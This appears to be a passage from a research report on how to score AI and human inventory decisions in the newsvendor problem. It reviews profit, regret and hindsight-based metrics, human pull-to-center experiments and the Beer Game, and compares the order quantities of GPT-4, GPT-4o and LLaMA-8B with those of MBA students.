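| Lost expected profit per day | 112.5 | 112.5 |
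| Share of the best expected profit | 89% | 0% |

The shop loses the same amount of money in both cases. Judged by the share of the available profit it earns, the agent looks like a good manager of the cheap product and a useless manager of the expensive one, because the best possible profit on the expensive product is only 112.5. An owner may want to know this share, but it depends too heavily on the margin to be a good measure of the agent's error.

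A tester can avoid this by comparing mismatch costs instead. The mismatch cost is the cost of unsold units plus the profit lost on missed sales. At either unit cost, the expected mismatch cost is 337.5 for the best order and 450 for an order of 150, so the ratio is 75% for both products.

*Large Language Newsvendor* also uses a score called profit efficiency, which it defines as the best order's expected profit divided by the actual order's. The paper's formula matches this definition, but both conflict with the score's name and with how the researchers use it. They treat a rise over the rounds as an improvement, but a better order would lower the ratio. An order of 150 at a cost of 3 would score 112.5%. At a cost of 9, GPT-4's average order of 175 loses 87.5 a day, so it would score −129%. Readers can't tell from the paper whether the small positive slopes it reports mean that profits rose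 or fell.

Regret is the total profit an agent loses against a stated comparison policy over a whole run, which makes it useful for scoring agents that learn. Suppose the unit cost is 3, and one agent orders 150 for three days and the optimal 225 from then on, while another is always 30 units off. The first agent's regret stays at 337.5 after the third day. The second loses 18 a day, so its regret is 1,800 after 100 days but only 270 after 15, and a 15-day test would favour it even though it never learns.

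### Optimal policy, hindsight and upper bounds

If a tester divides an agent's profit by the hindsight optimum, a perfectly rational manager's score depends on the product's cost. The hindsight optimum is what a shop would earn if it knew each day's demand in advance and ordered exactly that number. At a cost of 3, that is an average of 1,350 a day, or 9 on each of 150 units. The optimal policy without that knowledge earns 1,012.5, which is 75% of the hindsight optimum. At a cost of 9, it earns 112.5 out of 450, or 25%.

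Baek and colleagues use an even higher benchmark for InventoryBench, their set of 1,320 stock problems. They divide the agent's profit by what it would earn from selling to every customer without ever storing a unit, and describe this as a very optimistic upper bound. Even an agent with perfect foresight could not always earn that much. In a third of the problems, orders take four periods to arrive and the shop starts with no stock, so no agent can sell anything in the first four periods. On steady demand, where the assumptions of the OR rule hold, the rule scores 0.80. Part of the missing 0.20 is avoidable, but the score doesn't show how much. Two agents' scores on the same problem are still comparable, since the denominator is the same for both.

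The researchers also count every negative score as zero, because a few huge losses would otherwise dominate the average. This can favour reckless agents. An agent that scores 0.5 on one problem and −5 on another averages 0.25, and so beats an agent that scores 0.2 on both.

*AIM-Bench* measures how far an agent's orders are from the best orders in hindsight, instead of how much profit it lost. In its stock task, the agent orders on fixed dates and deliveries arrive after random delays. Afterward, the researchers work out what each order should have been, given the actual demand and delays. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They consider it more informative than costs or stockout rates, but it can rank models differently than costs do. They report that DeepSeek-V3's orders were closer to the hindsight orders than Qwen-2.5-72B's, but DeepSeek-V3's average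 cost was higher, at 794 against 649.

A deeper problem with squared distance from hindsight is that it can rank a biased agent above an optimal one. In the newsvendor problem, the hindsight order is the day's demand, so the fixed order with the smallest average squared distance from it is average demand. A shop that always orders the average, 150, has a typical distance (the root of the average square) of 87 units, while a shop that always orders the optimal 225 has one of 115. Schweitzer and Cachon concluded that people order as if they wanted to reduce this same after-the-fact error, so a hindsight score could reward an agent for sharing a human bias.

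The printed formula for the hindsight order also appears to contain an error. Suppose the next delivery comes ten days after this one, storage costs 1 per unit per day and a waiting customer costs 9 per day. A unit wanted on day s costs s in storage if it arrives with this delivery, and 9 × (10 − s) in waiting if it arrives with the next. This delivery should therefore cover demand up to day 9. The printed formula uses the storage cost where it should use the waiting cost, so it covers demand only up to day 1. If the researchers' code has the same error, their distances are measured from the wrong orders.

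### Bias and noise

An agent can be right on average and still lose a lot of money. Suppose that, at a cost of 3, it orders 300 on three days out of four and nothing on the fourth. Its average order is 225, its anchoring factor is 0, and it meets all demand on exactly 75% of days. Its expected profit is only 675, or 67% of the best. With uniform demand, the average loss splits exactly into two parts:

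average lost profit = (bias² + variance of the orders) / 50

Bias here is the average order minus q*. This agent has zero bias, so its whole loss of 337.5 comes from variance.

Any loss calculated from an average order is therefore a minimum. GPT-4's average of 182 at the low cost implies a loss of 37 a day. If its orders varied with a standard deviation of 43, the true loss would be twice as large. *Observation Bias*, a newsvendor experiment with human subjects, found that in three of four conditions, changes in orders from period to period accounted for more of the mismatch cost than the subjects' average order level did.

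Some of the variation may be demand chasing. When demand is independent from day to day and the agent knows its distribution, the best order stays the same, so any reaction to yesterday's sales is an error. *Large Language Newsvendor* counts how often an agent moves its order toward the last demand, and treats it as a sign of chasing if that share rises with the gap between the last order and the last demand. But Lau and Bearden (2013), in *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited*, showed by simulation that the usual measures give far too many false positives when orders are unrelated to past demand.

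Suppose an agent picks every order at random between 0 and 300. Its next order moves toward the last demand unless the last order lies between the two. All three numbers are random and independent, so the last order is the middle one a third of the time, and the agent seems to chase demand in the other two thirds of rounds. The share of rounds that look like chasing rises with the size of the miss, from about 53% in the quarter of rounds with the smallest misses to 83% in the quarter with the largest, even though the agent ignores demand. Random orders within a narrow band around 150 would give a share close to 50%. One way to get a fair baseline is to shuffle each agent's orders and recalculate the share.

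Lau and Bearden recommend the plain correlation between each order and the previous demand, which *AIM-Bench* uses. Kirshner and Moritz (2020) disagree in *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"*. They trace the false positives to autocorrelation, the dependence of each value in a series on earlier ones, and recommend regressions that estimate what fraction of the gap between the last order and the last demand the next order closes. The regression has the clear advantage of measuring the size of the reaction. An agent that orders 150 plus 1% of the last demand's deviation from 150 has a correlation of 1, but its orders never move by more than 1.5 units, which costs almost nothing. Correlations are also unreliable in short runs. In a single run of 20 rounds, an agent that ignores demand will often show a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction.

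### How many runs does a comparison need?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and demand is random too. Repeated runs on the same demand sequence show how much the model's answers vary, while runs on different sequences show whether a result depended on one lucky sequence. *Large Language Newsvendor* uses ten runs per condition, each with 15 rounds and its own demand sequence. Rounds within a run aren't independent, because the agent sees its earlier results, so each condition provides closer to ten independent observations than to 150.

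Paired comparisons, in which every agent faces the same demands, remove much of the luck. Suppose one agent orders 182 units every day and another orders 225, at a cost of 3 per unit. The second earns 37 more a day on average, but its daily profit has a standard deviation of about 890. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 3,900 days if each agent faces its own demands, but after only about 150 if they share the same demands. Baek and colleagues fix every demand and delivery time in advance for this reason. They ran the model 100 times on each of the three problems that they also gave to people.

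In the newsvendor problem, a tester can score each order by its expected profit, which the formula gives, instead of the profit the agent happened to make. Luck then affects the score only if the agent changes its orders in response.

### When the rules of the test change the ranking

In *gym-invmgmt*, Barati and Hu (2026) tested about 30 ways of managing stock in a simulated supply chain, all under the same costs and physical limits. They used 22 scenarios with ten random demand seeds each, and compared the methods with an Oracle that plans with full knowledge of future demand. This table gives the average profit of some of the methods as a percentage of the Oracle's.

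| Method | Steady demand | Changing demand | Shortages reduce later demand | All 22 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that simulates many futures, with forecast information | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| The same planner without it | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 |
| Neural network that learned by imitating an expert | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 |
| Neural network that learned by trial and error | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 |
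| Reorder-point rule | 86 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
| Language model that sets a controller's parameters | 77 | 54 | 58 | 60 |

The imitating network does far better than the one that learned by trial and error when demand is steady, and far worse when demand changes. The language model, a small version of Qwen2.5 that chooses settings once per run, does worse than the reorder-point rule when demand is steady and slightly better when it changes. The last column covers only four scenarios with steady demand, against ten with changing demand and eight where shortages reduce later demand, so a different mix would give a different ranking.

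Access to information matters just as much. The trial-and-error network had information about the demand process. It beats the planner that lacked forecast information but is 20 points behind the same planner with that information. A test that gave the information to only one of the two methods would measure the value of the information as well as the quality of the decisions. But more information doesn't always help a learning system. One network, trained with a method called SAC, fell from 60% to 40% with the extra information. Barati and Hu attribute the drop to poor training on one of the two supply-chain layouts.

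The Oracle is weaker in the scenarios where a shortage cuts average demand by 10% and each period without one restores only 1%. Future demand then depends on the agent's own decisions, so the Oracle can't plan for a fixed list of demands. Barati and Hu use an approximate method there and don't claim that its result is a true upper limit. They also trained many of the networks only once, so another training run might change the ranking, and they leave paired statistical tests to future work.

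### Scoring at the worst prices and costs

A test with one price and one cost can reward a lucky guess. A shop that always orders 150, whatever the costs, is exactly right if the critical fractile is 0.5. *LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping demand fixed and searching for the problem parameters at which the decision looks worst. The score at each setting is a ratio between 0 and 1. For the newsvendor problem, it is the best order's expected mismatch cost divided by the chosen order's. The paper reports both the lowest ratio over all settings and the average.

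When the list of demands is finite, finding the lowest ratio requires testing only finitely many fractiles. For any fixed best order and chosen order, the ratio moves in only one direction as the fractile rises, so the lowest value must lie at one of the fractiles where either order changes.

They applied this to demand forecasts, not to an agent's own orders. Language models predicted the weekly demand for 300 kinds of trousers sold by the retailer H&M, and an optimiser turned each forecast into an order. Averaged over fractiles, the models did about as well as a baseline that ignored the product and pooled the demand for all 300. They did much better in the worst case, which the average did not show. Two standard statistical measures of the distance between forecast and true demand ranked the models and the baseline differently, so neither could replace a score based on the decisions.

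For the shop that always orders 150, with uniform demand and a critical fractile r, the ratio is 4r(1 − r). It is 100% at 0.5, 75% at both 0.25 and 0.75, and 19% at 0.95. It averages 67% over all fractiles but approaches zero as r nears 0 or 1, so the worst case depends heavily on which settings the tester allows. In their pricing problem, the researchers capped the unit cost at 32 pesos for a cocoa product whose basic version sells for 44, because at higher costs a seller has to set the price almost exactly right to earn anything. For a shop, a sensible range would be the margins on the products it sells.

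The idea is harder to apply to agents that place their own orders, because the tester must rerun the agent at every setting. Each result is noisy, and the lowest of many noisy results tends to be lower than the true worst case. To correct for this, the tester can rerun the agent at the lowest-scoring setting with fresh demand sequences and report the new result.

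## How do people depart from the optimum in the same tasks?

People took these tests in laboratories long before language models did. In the newsvendor problem, they regularly order too little of a high-margin product and too much of a low-margin one. The typical order therefore lies between the best order and average demand, which researchers call the pull-to-center effect. People also make errors when running supply chains, setting prices and judging queues, but far fewer experiments cover prices and queues.

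### Orders too near the average

Schweitzer and Cachon recruited 34 MBA students at Duke University, but a computer error destroyed one student's data. Each student placed 30 orders, 15 for the product that costs 3 and 15 for the one that costs 9, without knowing how many rounds there would be or what the next product would cost. Before ordering, they could look up the full range of possible profits for any quantity and the chance of selling out. After each order, they saw the day's demand and their profit.

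The other 33 students ordered 176.68 units on average when the best order was 225, and 134.06 when it was 75. The bias was present in the first round, before they had any feedback. Students who started with the high-profit product ordered an average of 178.25 units in that round, and those who started with the low-profit product ordered 139.62. Neither average changed significantly over the 15 rounds.

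Prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, could explain this pattern, but only when an order can end in either a profit or a loss. Schweitzer and Cachon therefore ran a second experiment with 44 students, 24 of whom faced demand between 901 and 1,200. For these 24, even the worst outcome, ordering 1,200 units at a cost of 9 francs each and selling only 901, earns 12 francs. Prospect theory then predicts orders that are too low for both products, but the students still ordered too much of the low-profit one. All 44 had studied the newsvendor problem in class the year before, and those who faced the original demand range did no better than the untrained students.

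*Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the first experiment with 40 people at Cornell University and 40 at the University of Texas at Dallas. This table gives the average orders and anchoring factors for all five groups. The anchoring factor is 0 for the best order and 1 for an order equal to average demand.

| Participants | Order (best is 225) | Anchoring factor | Order (best is 75) | Anchoring factor |
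|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 at Duke | 176.7 | 0.64 | 134.1 | 0.79 |
| 20 at Duke, after a course | 186.9 | 0.51 | 142.2 | 0.90 |
| 24 at Duke, after a course, with 900 units added to demand (subtracted here) | 192.6 | 0.43 | 121.8 | 0.62 |
| 40 at Cornell | 196.3 | 0.38 | 131.3 | 0.75 |
| 40 at Dallas | 177.5 | 0.63 | 134.5 | 0.79 |

The new groups faced almost the same sequence of demands as the original students, because Davis and Flicker read the numbers off the original charts. The sequence was not unusual, which matters because an unusual one could have misled all three groups in the same way. Over those 15 days, fixed orders of 233 for the high-profit product and 82 for the low-profit one would have earned the most.

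Schweitzer and Cachon calculated from the average orders that their students gave up 5% of the expected profit on the high-profit product and 61% on the low-profit one. The profit formula gives almost the same percentages, although the maximum expected profits they report, 675 and 75 francs, are only two-thirds of what their prices and demand imply. The real losses were larger because average orders hide the differences between students. The standard errors of the two averages, 7.34 and 4.86 units, imply that individual students' averages had standard deviations of about 42 and 28 units. Including this variation raises the losses to at least 8% and 76%.

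Schweitzer and Cachon paid only one of their students, chosen at random, so most had little reason to try hard. Weak incentives don't seem to explain the result, though. When Gary Bolton and Elena Katok paid their participants for performance, people ordered in much the same way.

Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, combined 24 papers and found that the pull-to-center effect is very stable. In every row of the table, people are further from the best order for the low-profit product, but they found that this asymmetry varies significantly from study to study. It depends on how likely losses are, how the experimenter presents the cost of ordering too little, and whether people have software to help them decide. Zhang and Siemsen confirmed these influences in their own experiment and concluded that the asymmetry comes more from the design of the test than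 from human nature.

The pull-to-centre effect has exceptions. In *Revisiting the Causes of the Pull-to-Centre Effect*, Chinese participants ordered less than average demand of the high-margin product, although the best order was above average demand. The estimated weight they put on the best order, where 1 means ordering optimally and 0 means ordering average demand, was −0.13 for the high-margin product and 0.58 for the low-margin one.

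### Practice, training and professional experience

One day's result is weak evidence of whether an order was good. *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (Bolton and Katok, 2008) used two products that both sell for 12. One costs 3 and has demand between 0 and 100, and the other costs 9 and has demand between 50 and 150. The best order for both is 75, although average demand is 50 for the first and 100 for the second.

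For the cheaper product, an order of 75 earns 337.5 on average and an order of 50 earns 300. But the larger order does better only when demand is above 56, which happens on 44% of days, so a person who orders the average demand of 50 earns more on most days. Someone who could see what both orders would have earned would need about 50 days before the average difference reached twice its standard error.

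This helps explain what Bolton and Katok found. The bias persisted when they gave people 100 rounds instead of 15, when they cut the number of possible orders to three, and when they told people what the other orders would have earned. Making people place the same order for ten periods at a time did reduce the bias. Over ten periods, an order of 75 beats an order of 50 about four times in five. This change worked significantly better than telling people the expected profit of each of the three orders in advance, although it did not remove the bias.

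Much longer practice may remove the pull-to-center bias. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, people made decisions in nearly continuous time, so they saw far more results than in earlier experiments. The bias shrank substantially or disappeared, and some of the improvement carried over to the ordinary version of the task. Seeing the results of the same order many times helped people more than being able to try many different orders.

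Real managers get much less feedback than this, and it is often worse. A shop that runs out of stock usually can't tell how many sales it missed. Rudi and Drake, in *Observation bias effects on level and adjustment behavior*, found that people order less when they can't see missed sales.

Professional experience does not remove the bias either. Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012), in *Managers and Students as Newsvendors*, compared undergraduates, master's students and procurement managers using the same software. For the first 40 rounds, participants knew the price, the cost and some past demands. For the next 40, they also knew that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. They then took a tutorial on computing the best order and made 20 more decisions. All three groups ordered too close to average demand. They did better after the tutorial, but none learned within any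 phase.

The managers did slightly worse than the master's students after the tutorial. Among the managers, those with more education and those higher up in their organisations did better. An earlier version of the paper, *Managers and Students as Newsvendors* (2008), reported that managers' experience seemed most valuable when people knew only past demands, and that students caught up once they knew the demand distribution. But the published version reports that managers use information no better than students do.

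Hill, Moritz and Donohue, in *Individual differences in the newsvendor problem*, found that scores on a cognitive reflection test predicted performance better than job title, years of experience or college major. The test is a short quiz in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. People with high scores also chased demand less when the critical fractile was medium or high.

Schweitzer and Cachon suggested avoiding the bias by having managers forecast demand and letting a formula turn the forecast into an order. They also noted that a manager who knows the formula can still get the order they want by adjusting the forecast.

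### Why do people do this?

Dislike of risk, losses, waste and running out each push orders in only one direction, so none of these motives alone can explain both errors. That left Schweitzer and Cachon with two explanations that can.

In the first account, people dislike mismatch itself. Suppose a buyer feels each unit left over, and each unit short, as an extra loss of k francs. The buyer's preferred order then meets all demand with probability

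(p − c + k) / (p + 2k)

As k grows, this approaches one half for every product, which means ordering the average demand. The Duke students' average order of 177 for the high-profit product implies a k of about 11 francs, nearly the full price of a unit. Their average order of 134 for the low-profit product implies a k of about 22. A simple dislike of mismatch would have to be twice as strong for the low-profit product as for the high-profit one, so something else must also affect their orders.

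In the second account, people start from average demand and adjust toward the best order, but stop too early. This fits every row of the table above, because it allows any amount of adjustment, from none to full. It doesn't explain why people stop where they do, or why the students adjusted further for one product than for the other.

#### Do people just follow recent demand?

Demand chasing could also pull orders toward the center. A person who always moves part of the way from the last order to the last demand will, over time, order the average demand, whatever the product costs. But this effect would take several rounds to appear, and the Duke students' first orders were already biased.

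The students also repeated their previous order in 64.3% of decisions, moved toward the last demand in 24.7% and moved away from it in 11.0%. So 69% of their changes went toward the last demand. This is weak evidence of chasing demand, as Lau and Bearden's simulations show, since purely random orders would give 67%.

Reacting to forecast errors is a mistake only when demand is stable. In a 2011 forecasting experiment, Kremer and colleagues found that people overreact to their errors when the environment is stable and underreact when it is changing. People seem to react by a similar amount in both settings, so they may not have a general taste for reacting.

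*Newsvendor "Pull-to-Center" Effect* (Bostian, Holt and Smith, 2008) presents a more careful learning model that combines fading memory, a focus on the profits people actually made, and some randomness. With a critical fractile of 0.25, demand is above the best order on three days out of four, so people who give recent days too much weight are repeatedly drawn toward ordering more. With a fractile of 0.75, they are drawn toward ordering less. The model's predictions track the data across the paper's treatments.

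*Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game* starts from the same kind of regret. After a stockout, people feel an impulse to order more, and after a day with leftovers, an impulse to order less. In the simplest form of the idea, each impulse is as strong as the money lost, and orders settle where the two average out. For the Duke products, this means

(p − c) × (300 − q)² = c × q²

which gives orders of 190 and 110. The theory gets the direction right for both products without any number fitted to the data. The Duke students were further from the best order than that, especially for the low-profit product.

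#### Do people think they know more than they do?

An overconfident buyer believes that demand is more predictable than it is. If the Duke students computed the critical fractile correctly but applied it to too narrow a range around 150, their average order for the high-profit product would imply that they expected demand between about 97 and 203, and their order for the low-profit product would imply a range of 118 to 182. But the students knew that demand ran from 1 to 300 and could look at the probabilities on the screen. Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation in a real business, where managers have to judge the range themselves.

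#### Could it be random error?

Su (2008) proposed an explanation that needs no bias at all. Suppose people choose better orders more often than worse ones but make random errors, with the probability of each order proportional to

exp(expected profit / τ)

τ (tau) measures how error-prone people are. When τ is close to zero, they almost always choose the best order, and when it is very large, they choose at random. If demand is uniform, the orders follow a bell curve around the best order, cut off at the lowest and highest possible demand. For the high-profit product, the best order is 225, and people can order up to 225 units too few but only 75 too many, so the average order is below 225. For the low-profit product, there is more room to order too many, so the average is above the best order.

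The model can match the average orders, but it predicts more extreme orders than the students placed. To give an average of 177 for the high-profit product, its bell curve needs a standard deviation of about 132 units before the cut-offs. About three in ten orders, or ten of the 33 students' orders, would then exceed 225, but at most three did in the first round with that product. For the low-profit product, about ten students would similarly have to order less than 75, but only one did.

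Kremer, Minner and Van Wassenhove tested the idea more directly in *Do Random Errors Explain Newsvendor Behavior?* (2010). They gave people seven possible orders and a table showing the profit for each combination of order and demand. In an example from their instructions, demand is equally likely to be 100, 200 and so on up to 700. An order of 100 always earns 7.8. Each additional 100 units adds about 0.8 to the profit if they sell and subtracts about 2.9 if they don't. The best order is 200, which earns 8.1 on average, while an order of 400, the average demand, earns 7.0.

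Kremer and colleagues gave some participants a table framed as an ordering problem. Others got the same kind of table with neutral labels, so they chose among "alternatives" instead of order quantities. The profits were the same, so the wording would make no difference if people only made random errors. But people with the neutral version chose closer to the optimum for both high-profit and low-profit products. Kremer and colleagues concluded that people use strategies that depend on the context. Random error may still add to the bias, but it can't fully explain it.

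Other experiments also found that the way a problem is framed affects people's decisions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes a 2013 experiment in which people ordered significantly more when they paid for the stock themselves than when customers financed it.

#### Can one fitted model cover everything?

Researchers can fit several explanations at once instead of choosing between them. Becker-Peth, Katok and Thonemann (2013), in *Designing Buyback Contracts for Irrational But Predictable Newsvendors*, studied shops that can return unsold units to the supplier for a partial refund. Each participant solved 28 one-off problems with different costs and refunds. The fitted model gives average demand a weight of 0.27 and the theoretical order a weight of 0.73, and it multiplies the cost of each unsold unit by 2.2. Contracts designed with this model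 for new participants did significantly better than contracts that assumed optimal ordering.

People's orders were predictable within the refund experiment, but the fitted numbers don't predict orders well in Schweitzer and Cachon's task, which has no refunds. They give orders of about 167 for the high-profit product, close to what the students ordered, and 69 for the low-profit one, about half what the students ordered. That low-profit prediction is also below the best order, while the students ordered above it. So far, no single explanation accounts for all the results.

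### Orders that swing along a supply chain

The best-known experiment on stock that carries over from one period to the next is the Beer Distribution Game, which John Sterman analysed in 1989. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player fills orders from the player below and places orders with the player above, and orders and deliveries take time to arrive. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.00. Customers buy four cases a week until the fifth week, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

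A single step in demand set off large waves of shortages and excess stock. The teams' costs averaged about ten times those of Sterman's benchmark, a good ordering rule with well-chosen settings that was not proven optimal. He found that players adjusted their orders to the stock they could see but accounted for only about a third of the goods already on order.

Forgetting about orders in transit can make a shop's orders swing widely even when demand is steady. Suppose one shop faces the same step in demand, from four to eight cases a week in week 5, and demand then stays at eight. An order placed at the end of a week arrives three weeks later, and the shop wants 12 cases on the shelf at the end of each week. Its manager orders what sold that week plus whatever is missing from the shelf, and forgets about orders in transit. The orders in weeks 5 to 9 are 12, 16, 20, 16 and 8. As these arrive,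 stock climbs to 32 cases, and the manager orders nothing for four weeks. By week 17 the shop owes customers 4 cases, and the manager orders 24.

A manager who counts orders in transit places one order of 20 cases in week 5, to refill the shelf and the pipeline for the higher demand, and then orders eight every week. The shelf returns to 12 cases by week 8 and stays there.

Even this manager's order rose by 16 cases when demand rose by four. In the bullwhip effect, orders become more variable as they pass up a supply chain, and part of this can be rational. A firm that sees demand rise should update its forecast. It may also save money by ordering in batches, stock up when prices are temporarily low, or ask for more than it needs when it expects its supplier to ration. Sterman's players did not know what demand would be, so some of their extra ordering could have been sensible.

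Croson and Donohue (2006) removed these reasons in their version of the game by keeping prices constant and giving all players the distribution of customer demand, which never changed. Players could learn nothing about future demand from a week of high demand, so the best rule was to pass on exactly the order received, and orders should have varied no more at the factory than at the retailer. The bullwhip effect still appeared because, as in Sterman's game, players gave too little weight to goods already on order.

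In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue let players see the stock levels all along the chain. Players still underweighted orders in transit and the bullwhip remained, but it was somewhat smaller because firms further up the chain could anticipate problems. Swings in an agent's orders are a mistake in this version, whereas in the original game they may be a rational response to news.

### Prices and queues

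People who set prices also depart from known optima. Davis and colleagues (2011) had people sell an item in an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Sellers could set a reserve price, below which the item would not sell, and faced one, four, seven or ten bidders.

The best reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders. If two or more bidders value the item above the reserve, the second-highest bid sets the price, and if none does, there is no sale. A small change in the reserve matters only when exactly one bidder values the item at or above it, so the seller should set it as if facing a single buyer. Suppose values run from 0 to 100 and the probability that a bidder's value is below v is the cube root of v/100, which is one reading of the distribution in the experiment. The price that earns the most on average from a single buyer is then 42, which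 the buyer accepts a quarter of the time. But sellers in the experiment raised the reserve when there were more bidders.

*Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors* reports that people also showed a pull to the center in a price-gouging game with the same mathematics as the newsvendor problem. This suggests that the bias doesn't depend on thinking about stock, but it doesn't show how people would price a shelf of coats as a deadline approaches.

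The evidence on queues is thinner, since only one of the nine published operations experiments that Zhang and colleagues use involves a queue. In that experiment, Kremer and Debo (2016) studied customers who decide whether to buy after seeing how long the wait is. Some customers know the product's quality and some don't. For those who don't, a longer queue means a longer wait but also gives a clue about quality.

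Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of passers-by know which it is and go in only if it is good. The other half don't know and go in half the time. The restaurant has a 75% chance of being good if the last passer-by went in, and a 25% chance if not. Suppose also that a good meal is worth 10, a bad one is worth nothing, the price is 4, and waiting behind one person reduces the payoff by 1. An uninformed newcomer should expect to lose 1.5 by entering the empty restaurant and to gain 2.5 by joining a queue of one. Kremer and Debo hypothesized that the presence of informed customers would make uninformed ones less likely to buy when the wait is short and more likely to buy when it is long.

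In Naor's queue, by contrast, everyone knows what service is worth, so a longer queue is only a reason to leave. Scoring the restaurant's customers against Naor's rule would therefore count a sensible inference as an error.

These results don't show how well people manage a queue. In 2000, Schweitzer and Cachon noted that researchers had studied the preferences of customers in queues but not the decisions of managers who control or design them. Zhang and colleagues drew their nine experiments from a collection whose other queueing experiment measures how fast people work, not whom they choose to admit or serve first. This report has no human benchmark for the c-mu rule or for limits on queue length that is comparable to the five groups of newsvendors.

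### People as a baseline

Testers can use the human results to choose which conditions an agent should face. These should include both a high-profit and a low-profit product, because testing only one can't show whether the agent orders too little of everything or too near the average. They should also include stable demand, which exposes demand chasing, and slow deliveries, which expose a failure to count orders in transit.

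A human average is a poor standard for judging an agent, however. An agent that orders 185 units of the high-profit product does better than the average order at Dallas but worse than the average at Cornell, although both groups did the same task. For the low-profit product, an agent that orders 110 beats the average order in every row of the table but still gives up 22% of the expected profit. The comparison can also depend on the product. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, GPT-4's average orders of 182 and 175 were better than the Duke students' for one product and much worse for the other.

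People and models can make the same error for different reasons. The same average order quantity can result from anchoring, regret, overconfidence or noise. Experimenters had to vary the wording, payoffs and feedback to distinguish these causes in people, and they would need to make similar changes to distinguish them in a model.

Outside the laboratory, a comparison with managers can show that profits could be higher, but not how much higher. Schweitzer and Cachon cite a 1996 study by Fisher and Raman, in which an algorithm based on the newsvendor problem raised a fashion company's profits by about 60% over its managers' own decisions. The managers had ordered systematically less than the algorithm recommended. An agent that matched these experienced managers would have missed all of that gain, and even one that matched the algorithm might have fallen short of the company's true optimum,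 which nobody knew.

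## Do language models order like people in the newsvendor problem?

Language models can make the same two errors as people, ordering too little of a high-margin product and too much of a low-margin one. But the three models with the most detailed results barely changed their orders when the unit cost tripled, while people cut theirs substantially. Two of the three came close to the optimal orders when the prompt included the formula for them. All three models are old, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with the reasoning models of 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering.

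### Eighteen biases and no order quantity

In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases found in people. They asked each model every question 30 times, starting afresh each time. They also reworded every test twice, once as a decision about stock or suppliers and once as another operations decision, such as staffing or maintenance.

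None of the tests requires the model to produce an order quantity. The one labelled "newsvendor" is a choice between two orders whose profits are given in the prompt, with high and low demand equally likely. The smaller order earns $5,500 if demand is high and $4,500 if it is low. The larger order earns $9,000 or $1,000, so both average $5,000. In a second version, the larger order earns $9,500 when demand is high, which raises its average to $5,250. GPT-4 usually picked the smaller order in both versions, giving up $250 on average in the second. This shows caution, but it doesn't violate an assigned goal, because GPT-4 was asked only which option is "better", with no mention of average profit.

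In the staffing version, a manager chooses between two plans for nurses. The riskier plan costs $5,250 on average and the safer one $5,000, so a manager who minimises expected cost should pick the safer plan. The appendix describes the riskier plan as having the higher expected value, but the amounts are costs. The cautious answer is therefore correct in this version, although it is a mistake in the stock version.

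Some of the other tests do have right answers, and GPT-4 did well on most of them. It answered all three questions on the standard cognitive reflection test correctly every time, while people average 1.24. It correctly calculated the chance that a positive medical test indicates a rare disease. But on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, it did worse than GPT-3.5 and made more of the mistakes that people make. *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a summary from INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, reports human-like biases in nearly half of the tests.

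One prompt asked the model to decide at random, for each of 50 days, whether to stock an extra 100 units, with a 50% chance each day. One day's decision should not depend on the last, but GPT-4 alternated far too often, with a correlation of −0.42 between consecutive days, compared with −0.18 for GPT-3.5. People make the same mistake when they make up a sequence of coin tosses. A newsagent who expected demand to alternate like this would order less after a busy day, which is the opposite of demand chasing.

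### Orders that hardly respond to cost

Su, Lang and Chen studied GPT-4 on the newsvendor problem in 2023, and *Large Language Newsvendor* later examined three models in much more detail. For the later paper, the researchers ran LLaMA-8B on their own machines and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They took the prices, currency and demand range in the prompt from Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, and instructed the model to maximise total profit and explain its reasoning. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers varied which of the two products came first.

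The table gives the average orders when demand is uniform and the prompt contains no formula. The researchers do not report expected profits, so these were calculated by applying the profit formula to each average order.

| Who orders | Order at cost 3 | Expected profit | Order at cost 9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,012.5 | 75 | 112.5 |
| Duke students | 176.7 | 965.8 | 134.1 | 42.7 |
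| GPT-4 | 182.4 | 976.2 | 175.3 | −88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 176.0 | 964.5 | 168.9 | −63.8 |
| LLaMA-8B | 147.7 | 893.1 | 158.5 | −26.8 |
| A shop that always orders 150 | 150 | 900.0 | 150 | 0.0 |

At a cost of 3, the two GPT models seem to order like people. At a cost of 9, all three models lose money, while the students' average order earns about 43 a day. The models' true results were probably worse than the table shows, because their orders varied.

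The researchers conclude that the models reproduce the pull-to-center effect and sometimes amplify it. GPT-4's error on the expensive product was 100 units, 70% larger than the students' 59, but its error on the cheap product was smaller than theirs. "Pull to center" also describes the models' orders poorly. Someone who starts from average demand and adjusts too little would order between 75 units of the expensive product, the optimal order, and 150, the average demand. All three models ordered more than 150. When the cost rose from 3 to 9, the optimal order fell by 150 units. The students cut their average order by 43 units, both GPT models cut theirs by 7, and LLaMA-8B raised its order by 11.

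A simpler description is that the GPT models ordered about 175 units whatever the cost. At the low cost, this happens to produce the same error as human anchoring. If the shop sells both products equally often, GPT-4o earns almost exactly as much as a shop that always orders 150, and the other two models earn less.

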